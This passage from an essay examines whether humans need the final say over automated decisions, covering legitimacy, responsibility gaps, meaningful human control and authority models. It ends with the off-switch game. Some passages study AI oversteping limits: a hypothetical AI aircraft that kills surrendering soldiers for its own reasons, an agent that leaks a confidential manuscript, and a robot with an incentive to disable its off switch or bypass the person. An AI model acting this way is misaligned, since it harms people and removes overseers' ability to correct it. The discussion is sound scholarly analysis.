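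The plumber's score probably came from a tool. If the agency uses a fixed formula, it is easier to predict the score by calculating it than by supposing that the formula wants to avoid bad debts. But supposing that the bank wants its money back predicts a great deal of what the bank does, so on List's account the bank itself can be the agent that refused the plumber. An AI agent that asked applicants for documents and negotiated terms with them would be a better candidate than the formula for a decision-maker in its own right.

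On this account, "machine decisions are not final" is best read as a factual claim that the officers' own beliefs and aims help to explain who gets a loan. The bank's record seems to count against that claim, since anyone who knows that a score is below 60 can predict a refusal and be right 99.6% of the time. But the record would look the same whether the officers honestly agreed with the scores or simply deferred to them, and an inspector under the AI Act would face the same problem. To tell the difference, the bank would have to slip some wrong scores into the queue and see whether the officers followed the score or the file. The plumber's score of 57 was wrong, and his officer followed it.

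### Deciding as a status

Institutions often don't need to know what anyone was thinking. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the American philosopher John Searle describes status functions, which are powers that things have only because people collectively accept that they have a certain status. A banknote buys bread because people accept it as money, not because of anything in the paper. Searle's formula is "X counts as Y in context C". In a bank, a signature at the bottom of a form counts as a refusal of credit.

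Searle denies that a computer understands anything merely by running a program, but his account of institutions allows a legislature to give a computer's output the status of a decision without settling whether the computer understands it. British benefits law already does this by permitting a computer to decide claims under a responsible officer.

Whether "machine decisions are not final" is true then depends on the law. It could be true of one bank and false of another that runs identical software in a different country. Even within one country, the plumber's 57 might count as a decision in itself or only as information the bank used in making one, and courts have had to rule on that question. Depending on the law, the answer might give the plumber a right to reasons, a right to a review, or nothing.

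Practice may also displace the written rules, as in Hart's "scorer's discretion". If everyone at the bank treats a score of 57 as a refusal, it arguably counts as one there. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) proposes using decision logs, maps of who influences whom, and structured interviews to measure the gap between the authority a company documents and the authority people exercise. Shariff, an independent researcher, has not yet tested the method.

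His account of how the gap arises is still useful. The same authority exists as a person's standing among colleagues, as a written procedure and as a software permission, and different teams maintain each one. The manual might let the plumber's officer lend to him while her screen has no button for it. Shariff argues that human judgment used to handle such mismatches, and that AI agents remove that judgment.

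### Danaher's argument from legitimacy

Suppose that the algorithms were more accurate than officials. It might still matter who decides. John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), argues that rule by algorithm can threaten the legitimacy of public decisions even when it improves their results. By "algocracy" he means a system in which algorithms structure and limit the ways people can take part in decisions. People may remain in the loop, so giving an official the last word doesn't by itself put an end to algocracy. The argument has three steps:

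1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of the procedures.

The first step depends on Danaher's view that legitimacy requires both good results and a good procedure. If only results mattered, a court could legitimately mistreat witnesses whenever that made its verdicts more accurate. A respectful process that clearly led to bad decisions would be beyond criticism if only procedure mattered. Danaher models his argument on the political philosopher David Estlund's argument against rule by experts. Estlund holds that even if some people know best, those who live under a procedure need a justification for it in terms they can understand.

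One objection to the second step is that governments could use systems people can follow. Danaher replies that trade and state secrecy are obstacles, that programmers often can't explain what a machine-learning model produces, and that most algorithms work on top of many others. He also thinks a general explanation isn't enough. Taxpayers may know that a system picks out likely tax evaders, but they must also be able to scrutinise and challenge the factors it uses.

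Danaher doubts that human review would solve the problem. A reviewer who can't interpret the system can't second-guess it. If she can interpret it, she is probably a specialist whom everyone else has to trust, which brings back rule by experts. So a procedure may fail Danaher's test even when a person makes the final decision. A procedure without an official could also do better on comprehension, since claimants may find a short, published formula applied by a computer easier to understand than a caseworker's discretion.

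Danaher's argument concerns public bodies that can coerce people. It applies more clearly to the cleaner who claimed housing support than to the plumber, who can try another bank.

The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can make decisions fairer, because officials have implicit biases and limiting their discretion can protect minorities. He suggests that some of the unease about automation comes from a majority that expects human officials to favour its members. Danaher doesn't endorse this argument, because programmers can build the same biases into software. But he accepts that gains in fairness and accuracy have to be weighed against the loss of participation, which is partly why he doesn't recommend simply dismantling automated systems.

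Critics can also point out that citizens already defer to experts they can't follow. Danaher answers that this deference is a compromise we should probably overcome if we can, and that data mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. His answer makes the threat a matter of degree. A particular algorithm might be easier to follow than the committee it replaces, in which case the argument would support using the algorithm.

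The most serious reply is that opacity damages legitimacy only through its consequences, as when a claimant can't contest a refusal or an official can't give the reasons she owes. The public body has a duty to give reasons and hear challenges, whatever tools it uses. If a benefits office with an opaque model could still give a claimant the true reasons for its decision, hear her objection and correct any mistake in time, it's hard to see what would still be wrong with the opacity. Danaher could respond that no office can give true reasons for an output that nobody can interpret. The disagreement would then depend largely on the technical question of whether the explanation an office gives afterwards matches what the model did.

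### Judging people and machines alike

Danaher wants people to take a larger part in decisions, but Hardoon (2026), in *The ‘human exception’ in AI governance*, objects to the trust regulators place in them. Hardoon, a former chief data officer of Singapore's central bank, complains that almost all current governance treats AI as the source of risk and assumes that the person watching it is reliable. He gives the example of call centres, where AI voice agents need full transcripts, real-time checks for changes in behaviour and a kill switch, while managers judge human operators mostly from samples of calls.

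Hardoon proposes an "entity agnostic" alternative, in which regulators would judge every decision-maker, whether a person, a machine or a mixture, by the same measurable properties of the process: how far others can observe and control it, how stable and robust it is, and how well it performs. Staff would face fatigue monitoring, bias audits and limits on their authority, and insurers would price human error as they price machine error. Hardoon concedes that some people would find this invasive and dehumanising. The article is an opinion piece without data, but the same inconsistency appears in OWASP's autonomy factor, which requires only a signature.

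The bank could apply the idea fairly easily by giving its officers and its software the same test files, repeating some files to measure consistency, and planting mistakes like the namesake's debts to see whether each catches them.

Lending also shows where common measures fall short. A bank learns only whether the people it lends to repay, so its 996 refusals provide almost no evidence about whether the officers or the score were right. Equal error rates can also hide unequal harm. If officers at different banks each make their own mistakes in 2% of cases, an applicant whom one of them wrongly refuses will probably get a loan elsewhere. But if every bank uses the same score, with the same error rate, and the score is wrong about the plumber, every bank he tries will refuse him.

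If the software still beat the officers on every measure, the bank would have no reason under Hardoon's standard to keep a person at the last step. The case for keeping one would need a reason other than accuracy, such as the plumber's claim to an explanation from someone he can argue with and who can change her mind.

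## Meaningful human control and who answers for the outcome

When a decision goes wrong, people usually want someone to answer for it, which is another reason to have a person make the final decision. The plumber can at least blame the credit agency that put another man's debts in his file. Some philosophers argue that when a machine learns or acts by itself, there may be nobody he could fairly blame.

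### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave this problem its name. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. We normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does.
2. This is fair only if they can predict its behaviour.
3. The manufacturer or operator of a learning machine can't, even in principle, predict its future behaviour.
4. We therefore can't fairly hold them responsible for what it does.

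Matthias thinks it is unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines, and he doesn't believe traditional ideas of responsibility can close the gap.

The second step is too strong. People often answer for risks whose outcome they couldn't predict. For example, an officer who orders artillery to fire is responsible if a shell lands off target. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, accepts this about artillery but argues that autonomous weapons are different. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a malfunction. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that we owe our enemies this much respect, and that nobody could prosecute war crimes without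 such responsibility.

Sparrow then rules out each candidate for responsibility. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and a system that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer gave the order, but if the machine really chooses its own targets, his order didn't determine whom it attacked. The machine can't be responsible because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, which requires a capacity to suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

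Sparrow notes that a version of this problem arises "even when human beings have the last word". For example, software may use radar data to mark other aircraft as friend or foe with icons on a fighter pilot's display. If an icon is wrong and the pilot kills someone because of it, it isn't obvious that he is responsible for the death, although he made the final decision.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's argument presupposes something incoherent. A critic could ask how a machine can decide enough to relieve its commander of responsibility without becoming responsible itself. Sparrow's best answer is to compare the machine to a child soldier, who makes real choices that his commander doesn't control but is too young to be fully responsible for them. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues, against Sparrow, that future military robots could be blameworthy.

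In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but propose a "blank check" by which a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. Blaming that person is less unfair because she agreed to be held responsible. But Sparrow also thinks that grieving relatives are entitled to know the reasons for a death, and the person who accepted responsibility might have none to give them.

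A simpler objection is that the gap arises only where nobody could reasonably have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. An officer who knows that a weapon sometimes attacks people who are surrendering, and sends it anyway, has done something wrong himself. Mixed-up credit files are also foreseeable, so they leave no gap.

### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to prevent the gap through design. They ask what kind of control makes a person responsible for what she does, and how a machine could preserve it. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 introduced it there in 2013, according to Liu and Xu (2025) in *Human-controllable AI*.

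They start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, a person is responsible for an action if she has "guidance control" over it, which requires two things of the process that led to the action.

It must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in a broad enough range of circumstances, she would recognise a strong reason to act differently and would act on it. An agoraphobic man may see someone in the street who needs help and recognise that as a reason to go outside, but be unable to act on it.

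The process must also be her own, meaning that she has taken responsibility for it. She believes, based on evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may judge her for them. Brainwashing can prevent someone from meeting this condition. Relying on chance doesn't, so someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the outcome.

A person can have guidance control without being able to bring about a different outcome. What would happen in other circumstances matters only because it shows how the actual process is disposed to work.

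### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act. They turn the two requirements into conditions on the whole system of people and machines, and both conditions are necessary for meaningful human control.

A system meets the **tracking** condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it. The test, adapted from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, is whether the system would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. One image classifier told wolves from huskies with great success, but it was tracking the snow that appeared in most of the wolf photographs, not the animals. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

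A system meets the **tracing** condition if its behaviour can be traced to at least one of its designers or users who understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for that behaviour. That person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when he crashes, but his responsibility traces to his earlier decision to drink. If he crashed because someone had secretly tampered with his brakes, responsibility would trace to that person instead.

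Neither condition mentions a final decision. Liu and Xu summarise the principle as requiring that humans have "the final say" over lethal choices, and some writers on weapons insist that a person approve each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory doesn't require this, and it allows a system to be under meaningful control even when it fails to track its operator's reasons, provided it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of others, such as designers or legislators.

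### A brake nobody approves

Suppose a car brakes by itself when a child runs into the road. Nobody approves the braking, and nobody could in time. At 50 km/h, the car would travel 21 metres if the driver took a second and a half to press "confirm".

The brake can still meet both conditions. It tracks the relevant reasons if it would stop for a child in rain, at dusk or away from a crossing, but not for a plastic bag on a motorway, which is how the driver, the engineers and the legislators who required the brake all want it to behave. Its behaviour traces to a person if, for example, the chief engineer approved it for sale knowing how it worked and where it was weak. Neither condition therefore requires a final human decision, and requiring one here would damage tracking because the car would no longer respond to the child in time.

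The same brake could fail if nearly all the pedestrians in its training pictures were on zebra crossings, because it might have learned to detect the stripes, as the classifier detected snow. If the manufacturer bought the software from a supplier that had since closed and nobody left understood it, tracing would fail even if the brake worked perfectly.

### A reviewer with ten seconds

Suppose a benefits officer reviews refusals drafted by software. She can reverse any of them, and none goes out until she clicks to approve it. She gets ten seconds per file. On page nine of one file, a letter from an employer shows that the claimant qualifies.

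The officer has the final decision, but the outcome would be the same with or without the letter, so the process doesn't track the reason that matters most. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the same point about a person who pushes a button by reflex when a light comes on. The officer's process may track a few other reasons, since ten seconds is long enough to notice a missing signature. If the software had read the letter correctly, the process might have tracked the most important reason too, but the officer's click would not have contributed.

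The refusal also doesn't trace to the officer if she doesn't know how the software reads letters. It may trace to the manager who set the pace, if he knew what kinds of mistakes the software made. But she isn't automatically excused. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots, who normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. A pilot should check beforehand, or have others check, whether the system will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and didn't, a later collision may trace back to that omission. By the same reasoning, the officer shares responsibility if she could see on her first day that the job was impossible and said nothing. She has a much better excuse if her managers falsely told her that another team handled the difficult files.

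### Four properties for designers

"Respond to the relevant moral reasons" is not an instruction an engineer can follow. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, translated the two conditions into four properties:

1. The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain" and stays inside it. Car engineers already define the conditions in which automation can work, such as types of road and weather. The moral version adds where it ought to work. A hammer can injure someone, but that isn't an acceptable use of it.
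2. The people and the AI have compatible representations, for example of each other and of the situation.
3. A person's responsibility is in proportion to her ability and authority to control the system.
4. Explicit links connect the AI's actions to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

They reached these properties by structured brainstorming from the theory, not by testing systems, so the list is a proposal about what to check.

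One of their scenarios shows how the list could help. An employer asks job candidates to record video interviews, and software scores their facial expressions, words and tone of voice. The software learned from interviews with current staff and their performance reviews. The employer sets the pass mark, the software lists those who pass, and nobody receives an explanation of the scores. The employer hopes this will make the company more diverse.

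The third property exposes a problem, because the employer has the authority to move the pass mark but can't tell why anyone failed. If the software has learned to prefer people who resemble the current staff, moving the pass mark won't fix that. Giving a manager a veto over the final list wouldn't help much either, since the rejected candidates aren't on it.

### Control and the feeling of control

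Asking people whether they feel safe may not reveal whether they have meaningful control, because they can feel safe even when a system isn't doing what they want. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, searched interviews with 99 users of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta for passages about safety and trust, and classified whether the car had driven as the user wanted. It had failed to do so in all 37 passages where users felt unsafe, but also in 13 of the 54 where they felt safe. Some of these users felt safe because they could quickly take over.

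George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared drivers' feelings with measurements of what they did. They put 24 people in a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset and a force-feedback steering wheel. The car kept to 50 km/h on a two-way rural road, and the drivers could only steer. They had to overtake slower traffic while avoiding oncoming vehicles. Each person drove once without automation and eight times with it, four times in each of two modes:

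- In **shared control**, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel at the same time.
- In **traded control**, the automation steered until the driver pushed hard enough to take over, and resumed after she relaxed her grip for more than a second.

At some point on every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would hit him unless the driver intervened. The researchers had told the drivers beforehand that the system might fail.

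George and colleagues made eight predictions about how the modes would differ, and the data supported four. The differences below are in standard deviations and are positive when the value was higher in traded control.

| Measure | Prediction for shared control | Difference | p-value | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Shorter | 1.33 | < 0.001 | Yes |
| Greatest steering force | Lower | 0.57 | < 0.001 | Yes |
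| Smallest time to collision | Longer | −0.35 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Number of takeovers | Higher | −1.37 | < 0.001 | Yes |
| Conflict between driver and automation | Lower | −0.10 | 0.42 | No |
| Rate of steering reversals | Lower | 0.00 | 0.99 | No |
| Jerkiness of the car's path | Lower | −0.10 | 0.36 | No |
| Deviation from the automation's path | Higher | −0.10 | 0.48 | No |

Shared control therefore seems to have left a slightly larger margin of safety. The differences in reaction time and takeovers are harder to interpret because the researchers had to define both measures differently in each mode.

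After each automated drive, the drivers rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10. The researchers predicted 15 links between these ratings and the drivers' behaviour, and found one of them. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her intentions (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). A second link was significant but ran opposite to the prediction: drivers who reacted later felt more in control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014). With 15 tests at the usual 5% threshold, one false positive would be unsurprising. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.003, which only the first result meets.

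The car's automation followed a prerecorded path and never adapted to the driver, so the feeling of being understood came from how gently the wheel moved. George and colleagues observe that careful tuning might produce this feeling without any real adaptation. This is a reason not to treat drivers' ratings as evidence of tracking, which depends on what the system would do if the drivers' reasons were different.

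The sample was small, with participants aged 23 to 36 from one university community, and the researchers present their results as preliminary evidence for the method. They measured only the driver's control, although under the theory control can lie with engineers or regulators.

### When an agent gets every step right

Baum and colleagues apply the theory to AI agents by distinguishing proximal from distal reasons. Proximal reasons are close to a particular action, such as a reason to brake now or decline this meeting. Distal reasons are broader and less immediate, such as a plan to get home safely or a commitment to one's students. A self-driving car can respond perfectly to every pedestrian and junction and still fail to follow its owner's preference for a safe journey over a fast one.

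Their main example is an agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. It processes dozens of items an hour and declines meetings when the slot is taken or the topic seems minor. Each refusal makes sense on its own. But students tend to ask at short notice, when collaborators and journalists have already filled the diary, so by the end of the week most of the refusals have gone to students who wanted supervision. The group leader cares a great deal about mentoring and would never have agreed to this. The agent has tracked her proximal reasons for declining particular meetings but not her distal reason, which is her commitment to mentoring.

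Asking her to approve each refusal probably wouldn't help. She would see a clash in the diary, agree, and move on to the next one, so she could have the final decision on every meeting and still not notice what was happening to her students. If she studied each request closely enough to notice, she might as well manage the diary herself.

Baum and colleagues propose that she set out a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It would state the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, which values to weigh, and when to hand a matter back to her. She would later inspect patterns across many of the agent's actions and revise the agenda, because people don't know all their commitments in advance. She may realise only after seeing a week of refusals that she never wrote down "students come first". The agent's behaviour must change when the agenda does. If the technology can't yet support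 this for a high-risk agent, Baum and colleagues think the organisation should wait before deploying it.

Baum and colleagues' view that a person answers for her agent even when she isn't at fault is also a reply to the responsibility gap. Suppose that the agenda was sensible, the group leader inspected carefully, and the agent still exposed a confidential manuscript in a way nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues argue that she still owes the people affected an account, because she had an opportunity to prevent that type of harm when she chose her precautions. This is their response to the objection that she has nothing to answer for because she had no opportunity to prevent the exposure. If the agent ignored a good agenda, its provider owes an account too, and neither party's responsibility reduces the other's.

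Baum and colleagues close the gap for one kind of responsibility by ensuring that someone must explain the outcome, but they leave open who should pay compensation. Matthias and Sparrow were asking whom we may fairly blame, punish or hold liable. An explanation might be enough for a student who missed a supervision, but it is much less likely to satisfy the family of a soldier killed while surrendering.

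### Whose reasons, and which ones

In their 2018 theory, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say little about whose reasons a system should track, beyond requiring that they be human. This hardly matters for the brake, because almost everyone wants the car to stop, but it matters a great deal for the benefits software. The agency may want to cut costs, while the legislature wanted everyone who qualified to be paid. A system that tracked only the agency's wish to save money would refuse valid claims, and its critics would say it was tracking the wrong reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge such disputes and accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad goals.

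A related question is whether the system should track the reasons people actually have or the ones they ought to have. In the earlier example of the racist who oversees university admissions, software that moved applicants of colour down the list whenever he wished would track his actual reasons very well. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, sets out to resolve an ambiguity in the framework. According to Baum and colleagues, he argues that only good reasons count, meaning considerations that actually favour an action, whether or not they motivate anyone.

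That excludes the racist's preferences but creates another problem, which Veluwenkamp raises. Some good reasons, such as preventing suffering, may apply to everyone. If a system tracks a reason that everyone has, we can't use tracking to identify who is responsible for the system. Baum and colleagues answer that people's roles tie reasons to them. The group leader must protect unpublished work because she belongs to an institution with that rule, and must make time for students because she supervises them. This answer is persuasive for one person with an assistant. But they explicitly exclude cases where several people share oversight or where an institution is in charge, and those cases include most banks and benefits offices.

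### Whether anyone could enforce it

Critics quoted by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call meaningful human control ill-defined and say it gives designers no concrete guidance. Liu and Xu report that the concept has no universally accepted definition and is not yet part of international humanitarian law. A regulator who only ordered companies to "ensure meaningful human control" would therefore learn little from their replies.

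Tracking and tracing are easier to test than "meaningful human control" itself. To test tracking, an inspector could copy 50 of the officer's files and change one decisive fact in each copy, such as the letter on page nine. If the outcome changed in only four of the 50 pairs, that kind of fact would have had no effect in 92% of cases, regardless of who clicked the button. To test tracing, the inspector could ask the organisation to name the person who understands the system, then ask that person to predict how it will handle a set of new cases.

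Someone would first have to decide which facts should change an outcome and how often the system may miss them. The statute specifies many of these facts for welfare claims. There may be no such list for an agent that runs someone's diary, and the inspector would have to examine weeks of behaviour instead of pairs of files. The standard is therefore easiest to enforce where the law already defines a correct decision.

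## Mathematical models of who holds authority

Where the law defines a correct decision, an organisation can also count mistakes and calculate the value of giving a person the final say. That value depends on how often the person knows enough to disagree with the machine. Economists had already studied the same problem in firms.

### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Their model has a boss, the "principal", and a subordinate, the "agent", who can carry out one project or none. The projects look alike until someone investigates, and some are so bad that choosing none is better than picking one at random.

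Investigating the projects takes effort and reveals either what every project is worth or nothing. The principal learns the projects' values with probability E, and the agent learns them with probability e. The principal's favourite project earns her a profit of B. The agent's favourite earns the principal αB on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely their interests agree.

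If the principal has formal authority, one of three things happens:

- She is informed and picks her own favourite, whatever the agent proposes. The probability is E.
- Only the agent is informed. He proposes his favourite and she approves it, because on average it beats doing nothing. The probability is (1 − E)e.
- Neither is informed and nothing happens. The probability is (1 − E)(1 − e).

With E = 0.1 and e = 0.9, these probabilities are 10%, 81% and 9%. The principal can always overrule the agent, yet the agent's choice stands in 81% of cases. She approves it because refusing would leave her with nothing, not because she is lazy or weak.

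The model also shows how much formal authority is worth to the principal. Before subtracting her effort, she expects EB + (1 − E)eαB, which is 0.748B if α is 0.8. If she gave the agent the right to decide and both investigated as much as before, she would expect eαB + (1 − e)EB, or 0.73B. Her right to decide is therefore worth the difference, E × e × (1 − α) × B, or 0.018B. It is worth so little because it matters only when both are informed and they want different things.

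A superior also investigates less when her subordinate is more capable. Her gain from raising E slightly is proportional to (1 − αe)B, which falls from 0.60B to 0.28B if α = 0.8 and e rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency also increase the subordinate's real authority.

### Putting software in the agent's place

Aghion and Tirole wrote about people in firms, and *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that theories like theirs largely predate modern AI. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies their distinction between formal and real authority to AI, in words rather than equations. It argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep formal sign-off. Applying the 1997 equations to a reviewer and her software extends the model and is not one of its results, and the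 81% does not describe any actual office.

The model fits software imperfectly because its uninformed agent admits his ignorance and proposes nothing, whereas software often produces an output for every file. If the reviewer approves every output when she is uninformed, the software's output stands in 90% of cases instead of 81%. In the additional 9% of cases, the software had no good basis for its answer.

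A human agent investigates less if he expects his boss to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best when its managers are somewhat overloaded, because a busy boss can't stifle her staff's initiative. Software doesn't get discouraged, so this is no reason to overload the person who reviews its work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to establish how many AI agents one expert can oversee without getting too tired or making too many errors.

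The principal also approves automatically only because she prefers any serious proposal to none. Aghion and Tirole note that if some proposals would harm her, she can withhold approval until the agent shows that his isn't one of them. A benefits officer could likewise hold back any refusal letter that arrives without the payslips. This gives her some real control over cases she hasn't investigated herself, but only if she can easily verify the evidence.

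Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement that resembles a human on the loop. The agent starts without approval, and the principal can stop him later at a cost. She does so only when the loss from his choice exceeds that cost, so she lets smaller mistakes stand even when she notices them.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a principal who can give a decision to a person or an AI. The AI's choice may be closer to what she wants, but she may need the person to put effort into learning about the options. When she wants that effort, she is more likely to give the person authority, invests less in making the AI reliable, and may adopt a biased one.

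An officer who expects a good machine's decision to prevail over his own has little to gain from reading the file, even if he has no automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. Giving him the final decision might restore his motivation to read it, but the organisation then has to accept his mistakes.

### When overrides reduce errors

Suppose that software makes yes-or-no decisions, every error costs the same, and a reviewer can reverse any output. Reversing a wrong output makes it right, and reversing a right one makes it wrong. Let r be the software's error rate, c the share of wrong outputs she catches, and f the share of correct outputs she wrongly reverses. The error rate after review is:

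r(1 − c) + (1 − r)f

Review reduces errors only if the errors she removes outnumber those she adds, which means that:

c/f > (1 − r)/r

If an AI system handles 10,000 cases with a 5% error rate, it makes 500 errors. A human reviewer who catches 40% of them leaves 300. If she also reverses 5% of the 9,500 correct outputs, she adds 475 errors, and the total rises from 500 to 775. She is eight times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a correct one, but at this error rate her review would reduce errors only if she were more than 19 times as likely.

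| Software's error rate | Ratio c/f needed | Errors per 10,000 before review | Errors after review by the same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| 10% | 9 | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| 5% | 19 | 500 | 775 |
| 1% | 99 | 100 | 555 |

The same reviewer reduces errors when the software is wrong in more than one case out of nine, but adds errors when it is wrong less often. If a supplier improves its product beyond that point, an office that keeps the same review process can end up with more errors than it would have had without a reviewer.

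The In-Mind magazine article *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical medical system, DocBot, that is right in 90% of cases and is overseen by doctors who are right in 80%. If each case is a yes-or-no question, and a doctor always follows her own opinion and is equally accurate whether DocBot is right or wrong, she corrects 80% of its errors and reverses 20% of its correct answers. The ratio of these rates is 4, but it would have to exceed 9 for her review to reduce errors, because DocBot is right nine times as often as it is wrong. Her review instead doubles the error rate from 10% to 20%. A reviewer who replaces the machine's judgment with her own reduces errors only if she is more accurate than the machine.

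A reviewer can do better by overriding only when she has strong evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing such decisions with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity from response bias, while an error count combines them. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily she reports an error, given the evidence she perceives.

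In the standard version of the theory, the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for correct outputs and one for wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The reviewer who catches 40% of errors and reverses 5% of correct outputs has a d′ of about 1.4. If 5% of outputs are wrong, she does best to override only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely if the output is wrong as if it is correct.

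She would then catch only about 39 of the 500 errors and add about 23 new ones, leaving 484. That is the lowest total she can reach with the information she has, and the improvement hardly justifies reading 10,000 files. A reviewer with a d′ of 3, perhaps because her screen shows the payslips, could reduce the total to about 213. Telling the first reviewer to be more critical would lead to more errors, because she would override more often on the same weak evidence.

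The right threshold for how much evidence a person should require can also depend on the system's answer. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) reaches this conclusion by modeling a person aided by a system that sorts cases into two classes. An office that measures only accuracy may not notice that the person's threshold has moved. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that two designs can perform equally well even though one has changed how much evidence people require.

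### Unequal costs and selective review

Errors rarely all cost the same. Suppose that the officer reviews only refusals. The software's errors are then eligible people whom it refused, like the cleaner, and her own errors are payments to people who don't qualify. If wrongly refusing someone does more harm than wrongly paying someone, the condition becomes easier to meet:

c/f > (1 − r)/r × (cost of reversing a correct output ÷ cost of leaving a wrong one)

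If a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as a wrongful payment, the required ratio at a 5% error rate falls from 19 to 3.8, so the officer's ratio of 8 is high enough. Across the 10,000 refusals, she adds 475 wrongful payments and prevents 200 wrongful refusals. If each wrongful payment counts as one unit of harm, her decisions reduce the total from 2,500 units to 1,975.

Her time also costs money. At three minutes a file, she spends 500 hours preventing 525 units of harm, or about one wrongful payment's worth per hour. Whether that is worthwhile depends on her wage and on how bad a wrongful refusal is. The formula can't determine how bad a refusal is, and a claimant and a finance ministry may well disagree about it.

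An office can also send the reviewer only the cases the software is most likely to get wrong. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 files come from people with irregular incomes, and the software gets 300 of these wrong. The required ratio for this group is only 2.3, even when all errors are equally serious. The reviewer catches 120 errors and adds 35, so total errors fall from 500 to 415. With the same skill, she would add more errors than she caught on the other 9,000 files.

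Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, change the order of the decisions. A person and an AI system judge each case independently, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. If people are right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, the arrangement is right with probability:

ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

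If DocBot is right 90% of the time and each doctor 80%, this arrangement is right 92.8% of the time, more often than either the machine or a doctor alone. The second doctor is needed in 26% of cases. The first doctor can be outvoted by the machine and the second doctor, so she isn't guaranteed the final decision, but an answer takes effect only if at least one doctor reached it without seeing the machine's advice.

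In practice, human and AI errors are not fully independent. Across their ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that the tiebreaker rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, which suggests that people and machines often fail on the same cases. In all ten datasets, the arrangement was still more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, though only slightly in some.

These calculations require someone to know which outputs are wrong. Langer and colleagues point out that detecting unfairness requires first choosing a standard of fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that overseers always have a stable correct answer to compare an output with, as in their hiring-system example. A reviewer whose standard differs from the auditor's will appear to add errors even when she is doing what she thinks is right.

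A reviewer's catch rate also varies with conditions, and may fall when errors become rare or when several hundred files are waiting. A count of errors leaves out other reasons for having a reviewer, such as giving a claimant someone to argue with.

### The off-switch game

Humans also need the machine to accept their final say. A system with a fixed goal may do better at that goal by disabling its off switch, because it can't achieve anything once it is turned off. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) examined when a machine would have an incentive to leave the switch alone.

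Their game has one robot and one person. The robot's aim is to maximise the person's utility, but it is uncertain what she wants. It has an action in mind and three options:

1. It can act at once, bypassing her.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can tell her what it proposes and wait. She then either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Suppose the robot estimates that the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If she always chooses correctly, waiting for her decision is worth 6 on average, because the action goes ahead only if it is good for her. If she chooses wrongly with probability p, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10p.

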